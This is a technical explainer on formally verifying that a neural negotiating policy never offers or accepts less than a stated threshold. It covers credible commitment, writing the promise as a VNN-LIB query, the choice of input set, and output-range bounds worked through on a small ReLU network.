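# Formally verifying that a neural policy never crosses a stated bargaining threshold

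## What the promise is and what a verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically, from the network's parameters, that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Engineers have mostly wanted such proofs for controllers and classifiers, and bargaining is a less familiar use. Suppose two software agents are dividing a surplus of 100 from a joint project, and one of them, a neural network, announces that it will never accept less than 45. The owner's word is weak evidence for this claim, because the owner gains from being believed whether or not it is true. A proof, derived from the network itself, that it never settles for less than 45 in any situation would be much stronger evidence.

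The 45 is the agent's *threshold*, the stated amount below which it promises never to make or accept an offer. Its *reservation value* is the amount below which it does better with no deal. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) describes a high reservation value as a good back-up plan, because an agent that has one loses little if talks fail and so can hold out for more. Negotiators tend to keep their reservation value secret. For example, the prompts in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models, instruct the buyer never to accept a price above its reservation price or reveal that price. A threshold, by contrast, can only influence the other side if they know what it is.

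### Why a threshold has to be believed

Suppose the first agent could earn 20 elsewhere and the second could earn 10. If the second agent knows this and thinks the 45% threshold is a bluff, it might offer 25, which still leaves the first agent better off than walking away. If it believes the threshold, it expects an offer of 25 to end the talks and leave it with 10, whereas an offer of 45 leaves it with 55. Belief in the threshold therefore moves 20 units from the second agent to the first, although the project and the outside options have not changed.

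The same arithmetic makes the announcement hard to believe. An agent with a reservation value of 20 has a reason to accept a final offer of 25, whatever it said earlier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on the action is impossible or costly, and a *credible commitment* as one that other actors believe. The standard example, repeated in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and one throws the steering wheel out of the car in full view of the other, who now has to swerve. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic source for this reasoning. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, cites Schelling for the claims that credible commitments stabilise mutually beneficial agreements and that they also make threats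 more efficient.

Stating a limit seems to have little effect among current agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of language models buying from and selling to each other, buyers often kept pressing for price cuts after sellers had stated their minimum acceptable price. This is weak evidence about credibility, because the study attributes the behavior to a fixation on continuing the negotiation. A buyer with that fixation might ignore a proof as well, and a verified threshold helps only against an opponent that takes it into account.

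### What the weights could add

Unlike a human negotiator's brain, a program can be handed over for inspection. Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory on this in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose each player submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". The two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, including some bad ones.

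A bargaining threshold is a simple commitment because a party can keep it without reading the opponent's program. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) classifies commitments by whether one party or several must carry them out and by whether they depend on what others do. "Never below 45" is unilateral and unconditional. The paper describes this kind as perhaps the most accessible, though conditional commitments can achieve more.

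The trouble is that reading a neural network's program tells one almost nothing. The code is a few lines of matrix arithmetic, and whatever determines the agent's offers sits in thousands or billions of learned numbers. Leskelä makes this objection to the whole idea of agents that inspect each other's source code, which dates from a time when researchers expected advanced AI to have compact, legible designs. Her survey covers several other routes to commitment and finds problems with each:

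- A central arbitrator with far more computing power could examine everyone's intentions, but it might cost more than the trades it makes possible.
- Agents that already trust each other, because of shared components or a shared history, could vouch for one another. This extends existing trust and does little where there is none.
- A simple automatic device is easy to understand from outside, but it copes badly with unforeseen events and cannot express most interesting contracts.
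- A principal can delegate to an agent with different incentives. The delegation itself then has to be credible.
- Repeated dealings reward honesty while the stakes are low and reveal less about what an agent will do when they are high.

A proof about weights borrows from two of these approaches. It starts from full access to the network, as in the source-code tradition, but it does not require anyone to understand why the network makes the offers it makes. All it has to establish is a limit on the output, and that limit is about as easy to grasp as a simple automatic device. Leskelä's remark that interpreting an agent's decisions does not by itself make them verifiable in a particular negotiation also suggests keeping the two tasks apart. (Her delegation route returns later, in the form of an agent that leaves its offers to a small verified network.)

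*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), the most recent theoretical treatment, assumes for simplicity that all commitments are fully credible, which is what a verifier would have to establish. The paper, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, divides an interaction between two agents into two phases. In the first, each agent may commit to constraints on the procedure it will use to bargain, such as never accepting less than 50%. In the second, which begins once each agent knows the other's procedure, they exchange demands. Compatible demands lead to a split. If one agent has locked in 50% and the other 70%, both fall back on their outside options, which may include fighting. Procedures can also be conditional. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give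 in, and otherwise insist on half. The paper lists interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable among the capabilities that AI systems might develop, but little or no research has so far addressed how to verify commitments that AI systems make about their own conduct.

Even a perfect proof would leave some things to trust. The *kernel* is the mechanism that does the checking, and the *context* is everything that connects its result to the promise people care about. A parent who locks a games console in a time-delay safe can inspect the safe (the kernel) but still has to trust that the child will not play at a friend's house (the context). For the bargaining agent, the kernel is the verifier. The context includes the assumptions that the network being checked is the one that negotiates and that its owner will not quietly refund part of the 45 afterwards.

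### Why one might not want this to work

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, credible commitments reduce the losses that arise when parties cannot trust each other to do their part, and the ability to commit generally strengthens whoever has it. A buyer who knows the seller's true limit can skip the probing and make an offer that will succeed. The same work calls the ability to commit "dual-use". Ransomware, for example, becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data on payment. An agent that can commit to a fair share can presumably commit to an extortionate one by the same method.

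The most relevant danger here is that the two agents make incompatible commitments. If the second agent proves a threshold of 60 against the first agent's 45, the two add up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Each agent then takes its outside option, and together they get 30 instead of 100. Ordinary negotiators would probably notice the conflict and lower their demands, but the proofs guarantee that neither network will. Agents also have a reason to hurry, because whoever commits first leaves the other to adapt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of such a "commitment race".

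Leskelä notes, as some reassurance, that verification usually needs the cooperation of the party being convinced, so the target of a threat can decline to take part. DiGiovanni describes a similar defence, in which an agent closes its information channel so that the other side gains nothing by committing to high demands, at the risk that the other side does the same. Declining to verify looks like weaker protection against thresholds than against most threats, because Leskelä makes an exception for simple mechanisms, and it is harder to claim not to have seen a proof that is easy to check.

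### The query

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, arranged in *layers*. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by numbers called *weights*, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In most verified networks that function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If x is the list of values in one layer, W its table of weights and b the list of constants, the next layer is

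x′ = max(0, Wx + b).

The final layer usually omits the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b, which are fixed once training stops. Any statement about what the network can output is then a mathematical statement that is either true or false. A bargaining agent's network is its *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes (the round, the other side's last offer) to what it does.

Write f for the function that the network computes. A verifier receives f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and has to settle whether

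for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

In the bargaining case, X is the *input set*, the situations the promise covers, and Y is the set of outputs in which the agent neither offers nor accepts less than 45. The next section explains how to choose both sets carefully. In practice, the verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. For a threshold promise, a counterexample is also called a *crossing*, because it is a situation in which the agent offers or accepts less than the threshold.

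A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown" for a property that holds. The agent hearing the promise needs soundness, since an unsound verifier might certify a bluff. The agent making the promise would also like completeness, because a true promise that nobody can prove carries no more weight in the negotiation than a bluff.

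Testing can't prove that a policy never crosses its threshold, because it covers only the negotiations in the test. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a trained language model with 30 billion parameters never sold below cost when it negotiated as a seller on held-out cases, which the paper calls "perfect adherence". That result doesn't rule out a violation in other negotiations. Suppose a policy has four inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and crosses its threshold only inside one box 0.01 wide in every direction. The box fills a hundred-millionth of the space, so a million random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it. An opponent in a negotiation does not choose its moves at random, and has money to gain from finding the box.

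Directed search does better than random tests but still misses things. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) studied neural networks that run auctions, taking in bids and outputting who gets what and how much each bidder pays. It measured each bidder's regret, the most the bidder could gain by lying about its valuation. A 1,000-step gradient search for the best lie found, on average, only about 60–80% of the regret that an exact method established.

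### What has been proved about networks that trade

The published work closest to a verified bargaining promise is also on auctions. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) notes that researchers generally judge learned auctions by economic quantities computed from their outputs, and that formal verification is a separate, complementary line of work. Curry and colleagues started that line with proofs that each bound the regret for one set of true valuations. Their main experiments used one or two bidders, two items and networks with one or two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 128 units. The average proof time in these experiments ranged from a fraction of a second to about 26 seconds, but rose to about 160 seconds with two bidders and three items.

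The paper also contains a rule very like a bargaining threshold, that a bidder should never pay more than its winnings are worth to it. In one version of the network this holds by construction, because the network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 and charges the bidder that fraction of the value of what it wins, so a truthful bidder cannot lose money. Training for another version only penalised overcharging. That network still overcharged on roughly one set of bids in twenty, though never by more than 0.0083 in the reported tests, where each item was worth between 0 and 1. An error of that size hardly matters for most commercial purposes, but it does break a promise that the network will never overcharge. However, the built-in limit made the regret proofs much slower.

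In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) proved a property over the whole range of possible bids. Their networks, which have two hidden layers of 20 units, award a single item among two to five bidders. The property is that a winner who raises its bid keeps the item if the other bids stay fixed. For each pair of a winner and a possible rival, an exact solver searches all bids between 0 and 1 for a case where raising the winning bid gives the item to the rival or to nobody. If no search finds such a case, the property holds everywhere. If a search does find one, Guo and colleagues can use those bids in further training. With two bidders, a single training run was enough on all but two deliberately difficult bid distributions. With three to five bidders, some runs failed, but at least six in ten passed even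 in the worst case. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification restricts them to what they call "tiny" networks.

This proof is about the auctioneer's rule, not a bidder's or negotiator's promise about its own conduct. The threshold promise should be easier to verify in one respect, because it concerns a single run of the network, whereas the auction property compares two runs on different bids. But there appears to be no published proof that a negotiating, bidding or pricing agent keeps to a stated threshold. Most of the evidence on what size of network a verifier can handle, and how long verification takes, comes from networks that steer, control or classify.

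## Writing the promise as a query: the output condition and the set of situations

Before a verifier can check a bargaining agent, someone has to write "never less than 45" as inequalities over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Verification files usually state these inequalities in reverse, describing a failure. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a specification defines what counts as a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If the verifier shows that no input fits the description, the specification is *unsatisfiable* and the promise holds. If it finds an input that fits, the policy crosses the threshold on that input.

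### Offers, acceptances and packages

The simplest policy outputs one number, the share of the surplus that it proposes to keep. Write f(x) for that number in situation x and r for the threshold. The promise is

f(x) ≥ r for all x in X,

and the file that goes to the verifier describes an x in X with f(x) < r. Verifiers already handle queries of this form. One VNN-COMP benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, consists of networks with two inputs and one output, and the query is whether the output ever passes a randomly chosen number while both inputs range from −2 to 2.

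Small changes in notation can change the promise. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, did not support strict inequalities, so its user would have had to write the violation as f(x) ≤ 45 instead of f(x) < 45. An agent that sometimes asks for exactly 45 would then fail the check despite keeping its promise. Writing f(x) ≤ 44.99 avoids this problem but weakens the promise by a hundredth of a unit.

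A policy that answers offers usually outputs a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. Let a(x) be the score for accepting and q(x) the score for rejecting. The other side's offer, o, is one of the inputs. The promise becomes

q(x) > a(x) for all x in X with o < r.

Because o is an input, the condition o < r only narrows the search. The verifier searches offers between 0 and 45 for one where accepting scores at least as high as rejecting. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the same kind of condition for a robot, where turning left or turning right must score higher than going forward when an obstacle is directly ahead.

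Many policies can also make a counter-offer, so they can cross the threshold either by accepting an offer below r or by countering with a demand below r. Suppose the other side offers 44 and the scores are 1.2 for accepting, 1.1 for rejecting and 1.5 for countering. The policy counters, even though accepting outscores rejecting, and it keeps its promise if it demands 47 but not if it demands 43. VNN-COMP specifications can join conditions with "and" and "or", so one file can describe both kinds of crossing.

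Deals often cover several issues at once. Suppose the agents negotiate over price, delivery date and warranty, and score each issue from 0 (worst for the first agent) to 1 (best). If the first agent's utility for a package y is linear, say

u(y) = 60 × price + 25 × delivery + 15 × warranty,

then the promise is that u(y) ≥ 45 for every package it proposes. The package (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) is worth 30 + 10 + 3 = 43 and breaks the promise, while raising the warranty score to 0.4 brings it to 46. The owner can add this sum to the network as a last layer, with 60, 25 and 15 as its weights, which turns the query back into a comparison of one output with one number. When the other side proposes the package, the condition u(y) < 45 restricts the inputs instead. It cuts diagonally across their ranges, where a limit on a single offer just shortens one of them.

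A linear utility cannot represent terms in which the issues interact, such as revenue (price times quantity). The usual remedy is to build the calculation into the network. ml4acopf, a VNN-COMP benchmark on power grids, does this with sines and cosines that the file format could not express. The other side also has to know the weights, because a promise about utility means little if the owner can choose them afterwards. For example, the package (0.3, 1, 1) is worth 58 with the weights above but only 37 with weights of 90, 5 and 5.

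### A threshold that is itself an input

An owner might want to use one network in many negotiations, with a different threshold each time. The threshold is then an input, and the promise is

f(x, r) ≥ r for all x in X and all r from 20 to 80.

One proof covers every threshold in the range, but its condition has to compare an output with an input. This was awkward to express in the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a workaround.

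LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers had approximated the network with a set of linear formulas and wanted to check that the network's output always stays within a margin of the formula's, so the permitted range depends on the input. They added a *skip connection*, which copies the input values past the network's layers and places them beside its output. A final linear layer combines the two, so the specification only compares the result with fixed numbers.

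For the bargaining policy, the final layer would compute

g(x, r) = f(x, r) − r,

and the verifier would look for a situation with g(x, r) < 0. In a plain ReLU network, the copy needs one extra unit per layer. That unit has a weight of 1 on the previous copy and 0 on everything else, and since thresholds are positive, max(0, r) = r passes through unchanged. The extra comparison does not seem to make queries much harder. In the 2026 competition, nine tools settled all 60 LinearizeNN instances, proving 59 and disproving one, on networks with about 203,000 parameters. These networks have only four inputs, though, and each query covers only the region where one of the linear formulas applies.

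A drawback of the trick is that the verified file is no longer the deployed file, so the other side has to check that the extra units do nothing except copy and subtract. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, make a similar complaint about merging several networks into one before verification. In their new version of the format, a condition can mix inputs and outputs freely, so the skip connection is unnecessary. For a policy with six inputs, the last of which is the threshold, the main part of the file would look like this:

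```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [6])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[5] 20.0))
(assert (<= X[5] 80.0))
(assert (< Y[0] X[5]))
```

The first three lines declare the inputs and the output. The next two let the threshold range from 20 to 80, and the last line describes a crossing. Ten more lines would set limits on the other five inputs. Declaring the variables as "real" lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a computer rounds it.

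VNN-LIB 2.0 can also declare two copies of the same network and compare them. An owner could use this to prove that a better outside option never lowers the agent's demand, a property that compares two runs on different inputs. The old format had no formal definition, and solvers had implemented incompatible variants of it. Roy and colleagues formally define the new format and check the definition's consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new format, although tools used the old format when a file contained constructs they did not support.

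### A policy that rejects everything

A network satisfies every condition so far if it always scores rejecting above accepting and demands all 100 whenever it makes a proposal. Its owner could build it by hand in a few minutes, and any verifier would prove the promise at once.

This matters to the other side, which raises its offer to 45 only because it expects a deal in return. If the policy rejects everything, the other side gets its outside option whatever it offers, so it has no reason to raise its offer.

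The owner can exclude such policies with a second condition, for example that the agent accepts any offer of at least 47 in the last round:

a(x) > q(x) for all x in X with no rounds left and o ≥ 47.

This is another query of the same form, which a verifier can check separately. The drawback is that an opponent who reads the guarantee can wait for the last round and offer exactly 47. The owner could instead guarantee acceptance only from 60 upwards, which protects its chance of a better deal but leaves the other side unsure about offers between 45 and 60. Verification doesn't settle how much to guarantee, which is a bargaining decision.

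The figure is 47 rather than 45 because a ReLU network is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the offer changes the scores only slightly. If accepting scores below rejecting for every offer under 45, it cannot score above rejecting at 45. The two scores can at best be equal there, and a trained network is very unlikely to make them exactly equal in every situation. The two conditions therefore need a gap between them, in which the policy may accept or reject.

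### The box of situations

The other half of the query is the input set, X. A simple bargaining policy might have five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| o₁ | the other side's latest offer | 0 to 100 |
| o₂ | its offer one round earlier | 0 to 100 |
| t | rounds left | 0 to 10 |
| b | the agent's outside option | 0 to 40 |
| v | private valuation: the extra value to the owner of having a deal at all | 0 to 50 |

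A situation belongs to X if each of its five numbers falls within that number's range. X is therefore a five-dimensional *box*, described by ten inequalities, two for each number. Verifiers work well with boxes because the limits on one input don't depend on the others.

The ranges have to be in the units that the network receives. Engineers usually rescale inputs before training, and if this network takes offers divided by 100, the range for o₁ should be 0 to 1. If the network takes raw offers, using the scaled range would be a serious mistake, because the proof would cover only offers of up to one unit out of 100, which almost any policy rejects.

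Some real situations may lie outside the box. The other side might offer 130 by adding money from elsewhere, or the platform might extend the talks to twelve rounds. A simple fix is to clamp every input to its range before it reaches the network, so that an offer of 130 arrives as 100 and twelve rounds arrive as ten. Every input then lands in the box, and the proof covers it. But clamping is not safe for a threshold that is itself an input. An instruction to hold out for 90 would arrive as 80, and the network might then ask for 85.

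Clamping also does nothing about features that are not inputs at all. Suppose the other side offers 45, payable in a year. At an interest rate of 5% this is worth about 43 today, but the network receives the number 45 and accepts. The proof is still correct, although the agent has settled for less than its threshold in any sense that its owner cares about. (A policy that reads messages needs a set of texts as well, and safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses boxes around numerical encodings of sentences.)

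The box also includes situations that can never occur, such as 3.5 rounds left. The owner can avoid fractional rounds by checking eleven smaller boxes, one for each whole number of rounds from 0 to 10. Impossible histories are harder to remove. If the rules forbid either side to withdraw an offer, then o₁ is never below o₂, and half of the pairs of offers in the box are impossible. A verifier might still return a crossing at o₁ = 10 and o₂ = 90. The network would indeed cross the threshold on that input, but the crossing is a *spurious counterexample* because no negotiation can reach it.

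*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an input set can be too wide or too narrow. The set should cover every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. One encoding lets the second input range from −0.1 to 1.1, which can produce a spurious counterexample at −0.1. Shrinking the encoding until it fits restricts the first input to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the verifier misses some real cases. Missing real cases is the worse error because it can lead to a proof of a false promise, while a set that is too wide can prevent a proof of a true one.

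Adding the inequality o₁ ≥ o₂ to the file would remove the impossible histories, but the proof would then apply only if the rule is enforced. If a bug in the platform let the other side withdraw an offer, the negotiation could reach situations that the proof doesn't cover.

### Local and global properties

Most published proofs cover much smaller sets than this box. A *local* property concerns a region around one input x₀, typically all x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε for some small ε. VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark, for example, lets each colour value of an image change by at most 1/255. Marzari and colleagues write that the input set for a policy is typically a neighbourhood of one state, which allows for noisy sensors or errors in estimating that state.

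A local proof might show that a bargaining agent rejects every offer within half a unit of 40 when three rounds are left and its outside option is 20. This would be useful if offers arrived with random errors, but an opponent chooses its offers and can try 38 or wait another round. The threshold promise therefore has to be a *global* property, one that holds over the whole range of possible inputs.

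In one respect this is still easier than proving that a robot is safe. Marzari and colleagues distinguish checks on a single decision from checks on a whole sequence of decisions. The sequence matters for a robot because deviations that are harmless at each step can add up to a collision, so the verifier also needs a model of the environment. Breaches of a threshold do not build up in this way. A policy that keeps its threshold at every input in X keeps it in every round of every negotiation that stays within X, and the verifier needs no model of the opponent. (A policy with memory also has a hidden state, which needs a range of its own.)

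The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to a global promise of this kind is cersyve. Its networks are safety certificates for control tasks, which mark some states as safe. The verifier has to check, over an entire bounded state space, that no marked state violates the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the marked region once inside. The spaces have two to six dimensions, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A certificate that marked no states would satisfy both conditions, just as rejecting every offer satisfies a bargaining threshold. Yang, Hu and colleagues, who created the benchmark, use a training technique that enlarges the marked region (*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2024).

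Three tools settled all 12 cersyve instances in the 2026 competition, proving six and disproving six, with a time limit of about 90 seconds per instance. The proofs were harder than the counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines a search for counterexamples with a quick calculation of limits on the network's output, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties. The benchmark's networks also contain a model of the system they control, and Yang and colleagues note that when this model is itself a neural network, real-world use would have to account for its error. A threshold promise avoids this problem, so the cersyve results are encouraging for a policy with about five inputs and a few thousand parameters.

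There is also a more demanding property called *global robustness*, which requires that no two nearby inputs ever receive different answers. Writing class(f(x)) for the answer that the network gives, it says that

class(f(x)) = class(f(y)) for all x and y in X with |x − y| ≤ ε.

Athavale and colleagues point out that no useful classifier can satisfy this, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. A bargaining policy would fail at the point where it switches from rejecting to accepting. They therefore require agreement only when the network is confident, meaning that the probability it assigns to its answer exceeds τ. The strict version requires agreement when the network is confident on at least one of the two inputs, and a weaker version requires it only when the network is confident on both.

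The earlier method for this property had handled networks of only about 15 ReLUs. The 2026 work introduces TwoSafe, a tool that follows both inputs through the network together and tracks the difference between them. The table gives its results for the strict version with ε = 0.001 and a two-hour time limit.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | proved for τ = 0.6 in 1.3 seconds |
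| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | proved for τ = 0.9 in 0.7 seconds; ran out of time at 0.8 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | proved for τ = 0.7 in 6,742 seconds; ran out of time at 0.6 |
| Recognising human activities | 561 | 500 | proved for τ = 0.6 in 1.4 seconds |

These results depend heavily on the settings. With ε = 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the strict version for the activity network only at τ = 0.99. The ACAS Xu box was fairly small, with three of the five inputs confined to intervals less than 0.1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. "Global" here means everywhere in a chosen box. A threshold promise should be easier to prove at the same size because it involves only one run of the network, but these experiments did not test that.

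The size of the box can greatly affect how long verification takes. One crude way to verify a promise is to cut each input's range into slices and check every resulting cell separately. With ten slices per input, the five-input policy has 10⁵ cells, and a program that checks a million cells per second finishes in a tenth of a second. A policy that receives every offer by both sides over 20 rounds, plus ten other numbers, has 50 inputs and therefore 10⁵⁰ cells, which would take the same program about 3 × 10³⁶ years. Even ten slices per input is fairly coarse, because each slice of an offer is ten units wide.

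Real verifiers are designed to avoid cutting up the box this way and, judging by the table, they sometimes succeed. The activity network has 561 inputs and took 1.4 seconds, while ACAS Xu has five and took nearly two hours. This may be partly because training kept the activity network's weights small, which has helped in other verification problems. So the number of inputs is only a rough guide to how hard a promise will be to prove.

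### Who chooses the input set

The mathematics does not determine X, the set of situations the proof covers. The agent's owner will normally define it, because the owner has the network and knows what each input means. The owner also has a reason to make X narrow, since a smaller set is easier to prove things about and the verifier reports a successful proof the same way whether X contains every negotiation or only one.

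The input set should include low values of the outside option, b, and the last round, because the agent has reason to accept a low offer when b is low and time is running out. An agent that can get 60 elsewhere has no reason to accept 44, with or without a promise, so a proof limited to b ≥ 45 would cover only situations where nobody doubted that the agent would keep its threshold. In the running example, b is only 20, so an opponent who overlooks the restriction on b would raise its offer because of a proof that does not apply.

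The inputs b and v need particular care because the other side cannot observe them and the owner can change them after the proof. If the proof covers only values of v up to 50, the network could keep its threshold for all of them and accept anything at v = 51, so the owner could secretly turn off the threshold by changing v. The other side should insist that the ranges for such inputs include every value the software accepts, or that the verified network includes the clamp. The owner has good reason to include every possible offer, because the other side controls the offers and an opponent who reads the proof will first try any that it leaves out.

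Honest mistakes can do as much damage as a deliberately narrow X. If a typing error produces the conditions o ≤ 45 and o ≥ 54, no offer satisfies both, so X is empty, no counterexample exists and the verifier reports the promise as proved. The direction of a condition is also easy to get wrong. Marzari and colleagues define the output set Y as the unsafe outputs, but their robot example gives the safe ordering of the scores as Y, so under their definition a robot that always drove into the obstacle would pass.

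Auditing the specification is a much smaller job than auditing the network. The file for the five-input policy has about fifteen lines, and two simple tests catch many errors. The first is to replace the 45 with 99 and run the verifier again. An agent that sometimes settles for 50 should now fail, so a verdict of "proved" would point to an empty input set or a reversed inequality. The second is to check that every situation in the records of past negotiations satisfies the input conditions. A marketplace could spare both parties some of this work by publishing one input set, in its protocol's units, for all the agents that trade on it.

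## Bounding every offer a network can make

The most direct way to answer the query is to calculate how low the network's demand can go. Suppose a verifier establishes that

f(x) ≥ L for all x in X.

If L is at least as large as the threshold r, the promise holds. This approach is called *output-range analysis*. L can be lower than the network's true minimum demand and still prove the promise, provided it is not below r. Such a cautious bound takes much less computation than the exact minimum.

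*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formulation of the problem as finding an interval that contains every output of a network over a given input set, accurate to within a chosen tolerance at both ends. The paper was motivated by controllers, where an output outside the expected range might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. To find a lower limit, its tool, Sherlock, starts from a random input and adjusts it to reduce the output until the output stops falling. An exact solver then searches the whole input set for an input whose output is lower by at least the tolerance. If it finds one, Sherlock repeats the process from that input. If none exists, the lowest output found so far, minus the tolerance, is a guaranteed lower limit.

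For a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden units, Sherlock proved that the output always lies between about −2.69 and 3.00. It took just under ten minutes on a trained network with 1,500 units. But it solved none of 100 randomly generated networks with 250 units and half of the possible connections, given 20 minutes for each. The exact solver is the slow part, and the methods in this section don't use it.

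### A small bargaining network

The network below is small enough to check by hand. It measures shares from 0 to 1, so the threshold of 45 becomes 0.45. Its inputs are x₁, the counterpart's toughness, and x₂, the fraction of the time that is left, and both run from 0 to 1. The network computes

z = x₁ − x₂

c = ReLU(z)

s = ReLU(z − 0.5)

y = 0.7 − 0.4c + 0.4s,

where y is the share that the agent demands. The *concession unit*, c, lowers the demand when the counterpart is tough and time is short. The *stopping unit*, s, switches on when z passes 0.5 and cancels any further concession.

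| x₁ | x₂ | z | c | s | Demand y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The demand never falls below 0.50, so the promise is true with 0.05 to spare.

Sherlock could confirm this. Suppose it starts from the situation in the table's top row. The demand there is 0.70 and small changes in the inputs don't affect it, so the downhill search stops at once. With a tolerance of 0.001, the exact solver looks for a demand of 0.699 or less and might return the situation with a demand of 0.58. From there the downhill search reaches 0.50. The solver then finds nothing at 0.499 or below, which makes 0.499 a guaranteed lower limit and proves that the promise holds.

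### Intervals

*Interval bound propagation* replaces every number in the network with a range and pushes the ranges through layer by layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes methods of this family as executing a network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. The smallest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the range gives the new range.

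For the bargaining network, the calculation goes as follows:

1. z is smallest at 0 − 1 = −1 and largest at 1 − 0 = 1.
2. c therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. z − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so s lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The weight on c is negative and the weight on s is positive, so the lowest demand combines c = 1 with s = 0. This gives 0.7 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.30.

Since 0.30 is below 0.45, there is no proof. No situation produces both c = 1 and s = 0, because c = 1 requires z = 1 and s = 0 requires z to be at most 0.5. The method still allows this combination because it has discarded the fact that c and s depend on the same z.

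### Straight lines

A better method keeps z in the formula for as long as possible. Suppose the input to a ReLU runs from l to u. If l is at least 0, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Either way the unit is *stable* and needs no approximation. An *unstable* unit has l below 0 and u above 0, so its bend lies inside the range. The *linear relaxation* of such a unit traps it between two straight lines:

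ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and the verifier can choose its slope, α. (This is still the standard treatment: *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets it out for networks that encode data for transmission.)

A lower limit on the demand needs the upper line for c, which has a negative weight, and the lower line for s, which has a positive one. For c, l = −1 and u = 1, so c ≤ (z + 1)/2. For s, the lower line is s ≥ α(z − 0.5). Substituting both gives

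y ≥ 0.7 − 0.2(z + 1) + 0.4α(z − 0.5)

= 0.5 − 0.2α + (0.4α − 0.2)z.

This is a straight line in z, so its lowest point is at z = −1 or z = 1. With α = 0, the line is 0.5 − 0.2z, which falls to 0.30 at z = 1. With α = 1, it is 0.3 + 0.2z, which falls to 0.10 at z = −1. With α = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the limit is 0.40 for every z.

As the slope α rises from 0 to 0.5, the limit improves as 0.3 + 0.2α, and beyond that it worsens as 0.7 − 0.6α. The best limit is therefore 0.40, at α = 0.5, and the promise remains unproved.

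### How verifiers choose the slopes

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which starts from the output and substitutes backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain, much as in the calculation above. CROWN finds l and u for each hidden unit the same way, treating that unit as if it were the output. For the lower line, it sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

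The stopping unit has u = 0.5 and |l| = 1.5, so CROWN sets α = 0 and gives a bound of 0.30, no better than intervals. The rule is applied to each unit separately, so it doesn't account for how c and s offset each other in the final sum.

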